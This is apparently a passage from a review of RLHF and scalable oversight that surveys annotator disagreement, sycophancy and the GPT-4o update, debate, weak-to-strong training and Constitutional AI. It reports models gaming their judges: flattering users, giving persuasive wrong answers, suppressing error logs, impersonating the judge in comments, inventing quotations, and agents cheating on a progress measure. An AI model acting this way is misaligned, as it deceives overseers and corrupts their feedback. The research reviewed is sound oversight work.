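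Showing the answers in random order is a simple way to keep position from systematically favouring one model, although each label may still contain some error. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified evaluators were often inconsistent when the order was reversed. However, different people judged the two orders, so this result does not separate order effects from ordinary disagreement between evaluators.

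Length can influence judgements too. In PRIMEAPE, ten of the twelve AI judges favoured longer answers more often than people did. Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, since they may be better for containing more, but a reward model may learn to reward length itself. In Wu's corruption experiment, scores from the clean reward model had a correlation of 0.16 with length. When half the labels were wrong, the rank correlation was 0.39, so a model that had learned nothing about quality still tended to score longer answers higher. Cleaner labels may therefore reduce length bias even without addressing length directly.

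### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

As with stories A and B, training with a small KL penalty exaggerates even a slight preference. If people choose the agreeable one of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the reward gap between them is 0.20. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, the best policy with β = 0.05 writes the agreeable one about 55 times as often as the other.

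In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI judged that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also judged that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

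Before release, automatic tests and a trial with a small number of users had given positive results. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The company then promised to add such tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

OpenAI made several changes at once, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Collecting more ratings wouldn't fix the problem, because more data averages out random errors but makes a bias that most users share easier for the model to learn. The trial had the same weakness as the training signal, since both measured whether people liked the answers at the time.

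### When careful people disagree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but agreement is much lower on some tasks. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators gave the same label to only about a quarter of items. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) asked people which of two texts had more psychological depth, and measured agreement of 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each annotator appeared to weigh qualities such as empathy fairly coherently, but the weights differed between annotators, so they weren't simply guessing.

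Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, examined part of HH-RLHF by hand to find out why some labels are unreliable. Ordinary mistakes explain very few of the pairs with low agreement. The researchers attributed 37% of these pairs to different thresholds, such as how bad a flaw must be to count; 29% to different criteria, such as whether a good answer should ask a question back; and 28% to the subjective nature of the request.

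Yeh and colleagues also found pairs in which both answers were bad, mostly because both contained harmful suggestions or misinformation. The original form had no option for this, so annotators had to choose one of the bad answers, and the reward model learned from an arbitrary choice. A "neither" option prevents this. HelpSteer3's annotators had this option, and the developers removed every comparison in which anyone used it.

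Some apparent disagreement comes from how a project is organised. In PRIMEAPE, annotators called two answers equally natural in 2.5% of Hindi comparisons and 95.1% of French ones. Only 15 people covered all seven languages, so the gap probably reflects how a few of them understood the instructions. In HelpSteer3, two companies managed the annotators. Annotators at one company mostly expressed clear preferences, while those at the company handling the multilingual data hedged more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

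Developers often remove disagreement before they report on it. In HelpSteer3, three to five annotators scored each comparison from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The developers kept the three scores closest to one another and dropped the comparison if even these were too far apart. If five people gave −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, the developers would keep 1, 2 and 2. The final label would favour the second answer, and the data would not show that two people preferred the first. The reported agreement of 0.89 is for the scores that remained.

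*Skywork-Reward-V2* took a similar approach. Its annotators prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded those they couldn't decide. This is a reasonable way to remove noise, but it also removes cases where people want different things. It can make AI judges look better than they are, too. In the study with five annotators, an AI judge that gave a yes-or-no verdict matched the winning label 93% of the time when all five people agreed, but only 75.5% when no more than two did.

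The choice of annotators also affects the result. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that AI models matched trained coders better than crowd workers did on a text classification task. Training brings people closer to a common standard, which is useful if the standard is right, but trained annotators' judgements are weak evidence of what untrained users want.

Newer datasets include many more people than the 40 or so contractors behind InstructGPT. HelpSteer3 had more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries or regions, though they had to meet requirements such as a relevant degree or experience as a software engineer. PRISM collected preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, explicitly to increase diversity. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) borrows from sortition, the method of choosing citizens' assemblies by lot so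 that they resemble the population. A broader sample can change which view is in the majority, but a single reward model trained on all the labels will still favour the majority.

### One reward for everyone or one for each person

The best argument for aggregation is that individual judgements are noisy and groups are much steadier. If each person chooses the better answer 80% of the time, the majority of five people does so 94% of the time. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers. It repeatedly split its data into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each, and the reliability across halves was at least 0.966. Some questions also need a common answer. If one user wants instructions for harming someone else, that user's preference can't be the only one that counts.

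However, this argument assumes that people disagree only because some of them make mistakes. If 60% of people want short answers and 40% want detailed ones, a majority of 101 randomly chosen people will prefer short answers about 98% of the time. Adding more people makes this result more reliable, but it still doesn't reflect what the 40% want.

In contrast, Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that an average of different tastes may suit nobody. If each user can have a different answer, the 40% who prefer detailed answers can get them without any loss to the 60%. A user in the minority on formality, detail and tone gets an aggregated model that is wrong for them in all three ways. Gârbacea also draws on Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.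 The theorem doesn't apply directly to RLHF, as Gârbacea acknowledges, but it supports the general point that every way of combining preferences favours somebody. Personalised models did 15–30% better than others on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation.

However, people don't always prefer personalised answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information they had provided and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the non-personalised one in 41.9%. When it was told to personalise as much as possible, they preferred the personalised answer in 34.6% and the non-personalised one in 49.3%. A reward model trained on such choices predicted them correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge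 without this training. Teaching models when to use personal information therefore seems more promising than making them use more of it.

A personal reward model also has to learn from one person's unstable judgements, without a group to average out the errors. If that person likes flattery, the model will learn to reward it. Gârbacea recognises that personalisation risks manipulating people and exposing them only to views they already hold, and proposes allowing it within safety limits that apply to everyone. This seems sensible for clear cases, since users can choose different lengths and tones without harming others, while help with violence needs a common rule. The proposal doesn't settle who sets the limits, and setting them again requires combining different people's judgements.

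### Annotators who use AI

A label may come from a language model instead of a person. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. In an earlier study that they cite, 34% of participants on Prolific admitted to using language models for open-ended questions. Nine respondents to the researchers' survey said they had used AI to fill in some of their answers.

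Most of the 44 researchers had expected AI use, and many had taken precautions, such as warnings, attention checks or blocking copy and paste. These precautions can reduce AI use but don't eliminate it. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, but neither proves that someone used AI.

These figures are for written text. A comparison label is a single click, so it has no style to give it away, and the rate of AI use could be higher or lower. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a test for this case. It measures whether a worker's labels contain information that an AI model's labels lack:

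1. The developer has an AI model label the same comparisons as the workers.
2. The test takes only comparisons to which the AI gave the same label, say "A is better".
3. It measures how often a worker agrees with a colleague on the same comparison.
4. It subtracts how often the worker's label for one comparison agrees with the colleague's label for a different one.

Suppose the colleague also chooses A in 70% of these comparisons. A worker who copies the AI always answers A, and so agrees with the colleague 70% of the time whether or not their labels are for the same comparison, which gives a score of zero. A careful worker who also chooses A 70% of the time might agree with the colleague on 85% of the same comparisons. When their labels are for different comparisons, they would agree only by chance, 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so the careful worker's score is 0.85 − 0.58 = 0.27.

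On two real sets of subjective labels with simulated cheats, the method detected workers who copied an AI or answered at random more robustly than the alternatives did. It is less reliable at detecting people who read the AI's answers and mix them with their own views. An honest worker who agreed with the AI every time would also score zero, so a low score justifies a closer look but doesn't prove cheating.

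Some projects give annotators AI help on purpose. Skywork-Reward-V2 had models check objective answers before people saw them, whereas HelpSteer3 allowed web searches but banned language models. AI help can work well for facts. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested its effect on matters of opinion with 410 annotators. AI suggestions didn't make them faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the AI's. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate AI models, the models scored up to 0.56 higher in some categories, on a scale from 0 to 1, than with labels from people who had worked without suggestions.

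## Judging work that people cannot check

Careful annotators with clear instructions still choose badly when they don't have the time or knowledge to check the work, or can't see all of it. Suppose judges approve a model's correct answer to a hard question 70% of the time and a wrong but persuasive answer 75% of the time. If the reward is the share of judges who approve, the wrong answer's reward is 0.05 higher. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.05 and a starting model that writes both answers equally often, the optimal policy writes the wrong answer exp(0.05/0.05), or about 2.7, times as often as the correct one.

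The same judges might have passed a test before training. If they approve 70% of correct answers and only 30% of ordinary wrong ones, they judge 70% of each kind correctly. The problem appears only once the model learns to give persuasive wrong answers.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five evaluators from the freelance site Upwork judged the answers about passages, with three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run their own tests. Both groups saw outputs from before and after RLHF, covering 250 questions per task, without knowing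 which were which.

The researchers trained with three rewards. Two were reward models for the passage task, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. The third rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Reward in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
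|---|---|---|---|
| Passages: judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs: two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed after RLHF. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong more often than random guessing would have been. They used the full three minutes for both models' answers and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

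However, the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes serious faults in the training setup. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward models never received the passages, so they couldn't check the answers. When the policy couldn't find the answer either, it could improve its score only by sounding right.

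The critics repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on details other than the shortened passages. The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation or the programming experiment, in which the code had cut off roughly 30% of the task descriptions.

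The original figures therefore probably overstate how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They are better evidence of what happens when the source of the reward lacks access to the facts needed to determine the correct answer.

### What the judge does not see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this situation mathematically. The standard theory of RLHF assumes that the judge sees everything the policy did, s, and tends to prefer whatever has the higher true value G(s). Lang and colleagues assume that the judge sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s′ | o) about what might have happened. RLHF then learns the value that the judge expects:

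G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

Training on G_obs favours work that looks good to someone with those beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs graphics software, and the judge reads the log. If the installation fails, an error message appears in the log unless the assistant has suppressed it.

Suppose half of an assistant's attempts at an installation succeed. A success is worth 10, a failure with an error message −4, a failure without one −6 (because the user doesn't learn what went wrong), and not trying 0. Showing error messages is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3 on average, and suppressing them is worth 2. But a judge who sees no message about the installation can't tell whether it failed or the assistant never tried. If the judge thinks a hidden failure is 20% likely, they value the blank log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. They therefore value suppressing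 errors at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 4.4, and RLHF teaches the assistant to do it. The judge rates showing errors higher only if they think more than two thirds of blank logs hide a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy scores higher because it makes the judge overestimate its work more than the best policy would. Suspicious judges cause a different problem, overjustification. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a judge who takes silence as a sign that nothing happened will reward long logs, even if the user would be better off without them. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they worked hard, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

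The main theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same observation. If RLHF rates a policy as the best when it isn't, and rates a truly optimal policy lower, then the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the second. DPO has the same problem, and the proof doesn't require the model to intend to deceive. A perfectly rational judge who already knew exactly how the policy behaves, and so hardly needed to look at the log, would give correct feedback.

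One partial remedy is to build the judge's beliefs into the learning algorithm. In four small tests with simulated judges, this method found the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. It failed on the installation example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The judge's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two cases. Reward functions that strongly favour suppressing errors can fit the feedback as well as the true one does, and collecting more comparisons can't rule them out.

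The remedy also requires someone to know what judges believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses training the reward model only on what the judge saw, a simpler change for cases where the judge merely lacks information. A reward model trained on more than the judge saw may learn to connect the judge's approval with events the judge knew nothing about.

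Another approach is to show judges the consequences of advice before they rate it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the specifications. If customers rate the conversation immediately, the chatbot can get a higher rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K. In the alternative method, a model simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets the requirement before the conversation is rated. The chatbot's claims can still affect what the customer buys, but the rater then knows whether the television has 8K.

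A language model gave the ratings in training, but 200 people acted as buyers in the final test. Right after the conversation, they were about equally satisfied with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings (3.74 out of 5) and the one trained with hindsight (3.69). Once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

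This large effect shows how little an immediate rating can reveal. But the outcome of a purchase is unusually easy to simulate, because a product list is enough to check whether the television has 8K. No similar list exists for checking whether a research plan will work or a security system will withstand attacks.

### Debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, review the experiments on debate up to 2024. Debate helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

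Their own study had 507 participants and gave the debaters no hidden text. The questions covered ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

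| What participants received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the two debate rows are statistically significant. However, the judges who decided alone did worse than guessing (50%) before the debate, and more than four in ten still chose the false statement after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement. Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but these made up only 28% of the total.

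AI judges gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (which could be chance), and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of three identical AI judges discuss their verdicts. A judge outvoted by the other two gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time, but a wrong answer only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed models, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.

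The debaters in this study had not trained to win debates, so the results don't show what happens when a policy learns to exploit its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested what happens in that case, using mathematics problems at Google DeepMind. In the baseline, the policy, called Alice, writes a solution and a weaker AI judge decides whether the answer is correct. In the debate version, the same policy also plays a critic, Bob, who writes a short critique before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times, and Alice's reward is the share of votes that accept the solution, while Bob's is the share that reject it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

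Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline and 74.7% with debate. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. After the peak, baseline accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but accuracy with debate held steady. A developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training, so this stability matters more than the two-point difference in peak accuracy. In the baseline, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and late in training almost every solution contained them.

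Debate introduced new problems. Without a word limit, Bob won nearly every time by writing long critiques, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless designers restrict them. When they weakened the judge further, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply restored accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge, though she also began to use capital letters and make accusations.

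In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side it was on. Bob learned this slowly, but quickly became accurate when the task was only to classify solutions as right or wrong. A critic can therefore be able to tell whether a solution is right and still fail to convince the judge.

### Critiques and smaller pieces

A single critique may help a weak judge about as much as a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had stronger models solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles while weaker models judged the solutions. In the baseline, the solver argued for its solution unopposed. Adding a critic raised the judge's score (an average that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight) by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and didn't change it in the other two.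 Most of the gain came from the first critique, and removing the later rounds made no measurable difference.

In the three pairs where critiques helped, they lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving wrong solutions teaches a policy to be persuasive instead of correct. Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critique to help: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two pairs without a gain. With a critique, these judges checked the solution much less often and mostly summarised what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the conditions are plausible for human judges too.

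Elasky and colleagues also describe experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although some critiques described problems that did not exist. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes from two studies of human judges that it is harder to help people judge an AI system that is already usually right. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. A person who catches half of its mistakes but wrongly rejects one in ten of its correct answers will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time. Accepting every answer would make them right 90% of the time, but they would catch no mistakes.

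Task decomposition, in which a judge checks small parts of the work separately, has weaker support. Christiano and colleagues' amplification experiments used an algorithm in place of people. Kenton and colleagues tested a related method, without a critic, in which the policy set out its solution in numbered steps for the judge. Accuracy peaked below the baseline and then fell quickly.

Splitting up the work also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, a flawless 20-step solution has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, chance of having at least one step rejected. Checking each step separately also won't reveal a mistake in how the steps fit together. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested these aids on errors subtle enough to mislead people.

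### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalisation takes the supervisor's mistakes as given and relies on the model to learn something better than its labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the human supervisor:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples, mistakes included.
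2. They fine-tune a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (large model with correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. This is possible because the large model may already have learned, for instance, to tell whether a program does what the user asked. Training on the supervisor's labels then only has to get the model to use that ability, which can work even if a few labels are wrong.

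When trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when training also encouraged confident predictions. But the method worked particularly poorly for training reward models, the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

In Anthropic's later *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent a week on the problem with small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. AI agents based on Claude then worked on it for another five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could measure their progress as they went, and Anthropic reports that they found unexpected ways to cheat on the measure. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain vanished in production.

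Learning from human labels is probably harder than these tests. A large model has little reason to have learned the quirks of a small one, but it has learned a great deal about people, so training on human labels may teach it to predict what people would approve. In the example with approval rates of 70% and 75%, a student that predicts the labels perfectly will prefer the wrong answer. Burns and colleagues also point out that the training text already contained human-level work on the test tasks. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to bring out.

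Other studies support these doubts. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows that the method can fail when the supervisor or the data are systematically biased, as human judgements often are. Replacing people with AI supervisors may not help for long. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the gains from weak-to-strong training depend on the supervisor and the student having learned different things, and that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

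Developers could instead train only on problems that people can check, and hope that the model generalizes to harder ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) tested this with problems from six benchmarks, sorted into ten levels of difficulty. Models generalized less well as the difference in difficulty between training and test problems grew.

A more radical option is to use no human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that are consistent with one another and that the model can easily predict from each other. On a task where models far outperform people, this method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while five human annotators reached about 60%. It failed when the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, because the model had no way to infer this preference. *Three Concrete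 Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examines the related danger that the pattern which stands out most to the model is something other than the truth, such as what most people believe.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Optimists about human oversight argue that people don't need to match a system to supervise it. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, and many kinds of work may be similar. The help available to the judge should also improve as the system does, because the same model can produce both the work and the critique. Elasky and colleagues' results fit this view, since the three pairs that gained from a critic were the most capable.

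Sceptics can point to one of the same early studies of critiques, which found that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise. The outcome therefore depends on which effect grows faster. A 2025 study that Elasky and colleagues cite compared four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but in all four games overseers succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

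Checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. A judge who finds a mistake in the reasoning still has to solve the problem, because a flawed argument can end in the right answer.

The sceptics' most serious objection is that judges can't tell when the help has failed. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, but the first test requires knowing the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues also needed to know the correct answers to discover that the baseline was getting worse.

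Developers can plant known errors and measure how many their judges or tools catch, but planted errors may differ from the ones that training produces. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to spot bad programs. It had been almost perfect on programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write bad ones, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the team's own RLHF model.

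## AI judges, written principles and automatic tests

When people judge answers poorly, a developer can use a model or an automatic test instead. AI feedback and verifiable rewards already supply most of the training signal in the openly documented models. But the model still needs a standard to judge by, and someone has to write the test, so people do more of their work before training starts.

### Constitutional AI

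In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. They instead used about ten principles in plain language, which they called a constitution. They started from a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi.

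1. The model answers by recommending an app for the job (an invented one).
2. The researchers instruct the model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It writes that hacking someone's Wi-Fi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. They instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the idea.
4. The model repeats the critique and revision, with a new principle picked at random each time.
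5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the requests and the final revisions.

The critique is worth the extra step, because revisions were more harmful when the model rewrote its answer without one.

The second stage is RLHF, except that a model replaces people in judging harm. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model picks the better one in a multiple-choice question that includes one of the principles. The researchers fit one reward model to these AI comparisons on harm and to human comparisons on helpfulness, then train the fine-tuned model further on the reward model's scores.

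Bai and colleagues first tested whether language models could judge harm, using 438 pairs of answers in which they had marked the better one themselves. They compared the models with a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Language models of up to 52 billion parameters did nearly as well as the reward model, especially when they reasoned in writing before choosing, and the trend suggested that larger ones would match it.

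Crowd workers then compared the finished assistants and preferred the one trained on AI feedback to those trained on human labels for harm. It was also less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. However, the comparison didn't isolate the effect of replacing human labellers with AI. The earlier crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers, so the older assistants often refused to discuss anything controversial. For the new comparison, Anthropic told crowd workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Human labellers given that instruction might also have produced a less evasive assistant. The clearer advantage of AI feedback is that developers can change a principle and generate new labels without asking people to compare tens of thousands of answers again.

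Principles are also easier to inspect than labels, because anyone can read ten sentences and object to one, while nobody can work out what tens of thousands of labels reward overall by reading them. But each sentence has a large effect on the model, and Bai and colleagues admit that they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares alignment with legal interpretation, notes that the AI's feedback still rests on a constitution that people wrote. A press report it cites found that Anthropic had drawn on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

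### Reasoning from a written policy

In Constitutional AI, the principles guide the critiques and the comparisons, but the final model only learns from the results. Deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in December 2024, teaches the model the policy itself and trains it to reason about the policy before it answers:

1. People write safety policies that state which requests the model should refuse and how.
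2. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant policy. It works out in writing how the policy applies, and then answers.
3. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
4. The developers remove the policy from the requests and fine-tune the model on the remaining text, so it has to learn to recall the policy.
5. Reinforcement learning follows, with the judge's score as the reward. The judge sees the answer but not the reasoning, so the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good.

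For the Wi-Fi request, such a model might recall that the policy allows it to explain how to secure a network but not how to break into one, and then consider whose network this is. People write neither the reasoning nor the answer. The method still depends on how well the judge understands the policy and on what the model learned earlier. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model.

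Anthropic still uses both a constitution and crowd workers who choose between answers. It published a much longer constitution in January 2026 and reported that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank answers.

### Rubrics with visible weights

A constitution can ask for both helpfulness and caution without stating how much of one is worth how much of the other. A rubric splits the standard into items that a judge scores separately. If the reward is a weighted sum of the scores, a developer can see what earns points. Suppose a judge scores three answers to the Wi-Fi request, giving each item 0 or 1:

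| Answer | Fulfils the request | Enables harm | Suggests a lawful option | Reward with weights 1, −2, 0.5 | Reward with weights 2.6, −2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to break in | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Only refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses and suggests asking the neighbour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the first set of weights, the answer that suggests asking the neighbour scores highest. With more weight on fulfilling requests, the instructions for breaking in score slightly higher.

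Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward of this kind from Anthropic's 2026 constitution. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the document into a rubric, then revised it over several passes, ending with 329 items. Each item covers one behaviour, so overly harsh and overly soft feedback get separate scores. Some behaviours can't be identified from a single answer. For example, a model that agrees with a user may be flattering them or giving an honest opinion. For these behaviours, the model answers again without seeing the user's opinion, and the judge scores how much its position changes.

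The team set the weights using three open models with 12 to 20 billion parameters. Each model ranked a set of answers by the constitution and scored the same answers on the 89 items most relevant to the experiments. The team then statistically fitted the weights to best predict the rankings from the scores. Finally, they picked the highest-scoring answer to each request and fine-tuned the model on those answers.

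Anthropic's constitution discourages sycophancy, but the sycophancy weight fitted to rankings by Google's Gemma 3 was positive, so sycophantic answers earned extra points. The weight made this preference visible, whereas an ordinary reward model could have learned it without anyone noticing. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the weight with a penalty. After training, the models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, though some of the effect remained.

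The rubric also limited the damage from biased labels. The researchers altered a growing share of the labels for job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the policy, which then also recommended films by stereotype. With the rubric, recommendations hardly changed. One rubric item measures whether a model treats men and women differently, but no item records which gender benefits, so the reward could hardly learn the stereotype.

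*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats each principle as a voter that picks the better of two answers. It builds on a 2024 result that the best-fitting weighted sum can rank answer B above answer A even if every voter prefers A. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once. Gaebler and colleagues tested a version of the weighted sum that should prevent the most obvious of these errors. Apart from two items on political argument, it never lets a desirable behaviour lower the reward or an undesirable one raise it. If one answer equals another on those two items and is at least as good on all the rest, it can therefore never score lower.

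It is unclear how well the rubric would work under reinforcement learning, in which a policy can search for answers that exploit the judge. The team only selected from fixed sets of answers, and they cite work showing that policies can exploit rubric rewards. The developer also cannot directly control any behaviour that the rubric leaves out.

The same weights can serve different aims. By shifting weight between liberal and conservative arguments, the researchers moved the models' political lean across a range comparable to that of existing models. Visible weights make such a choice easier to notice, but someone still has to choose the weights. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) tries to base that decision on more people's views by deriving a constitution from the reasons and values they give. It also evaluates the principles, for example on whether they are clear and whether everyone they apply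 to could accept them.

The table shows what people still contribute to each method.

| Method | Written standard | Examples | The judge model's own training | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
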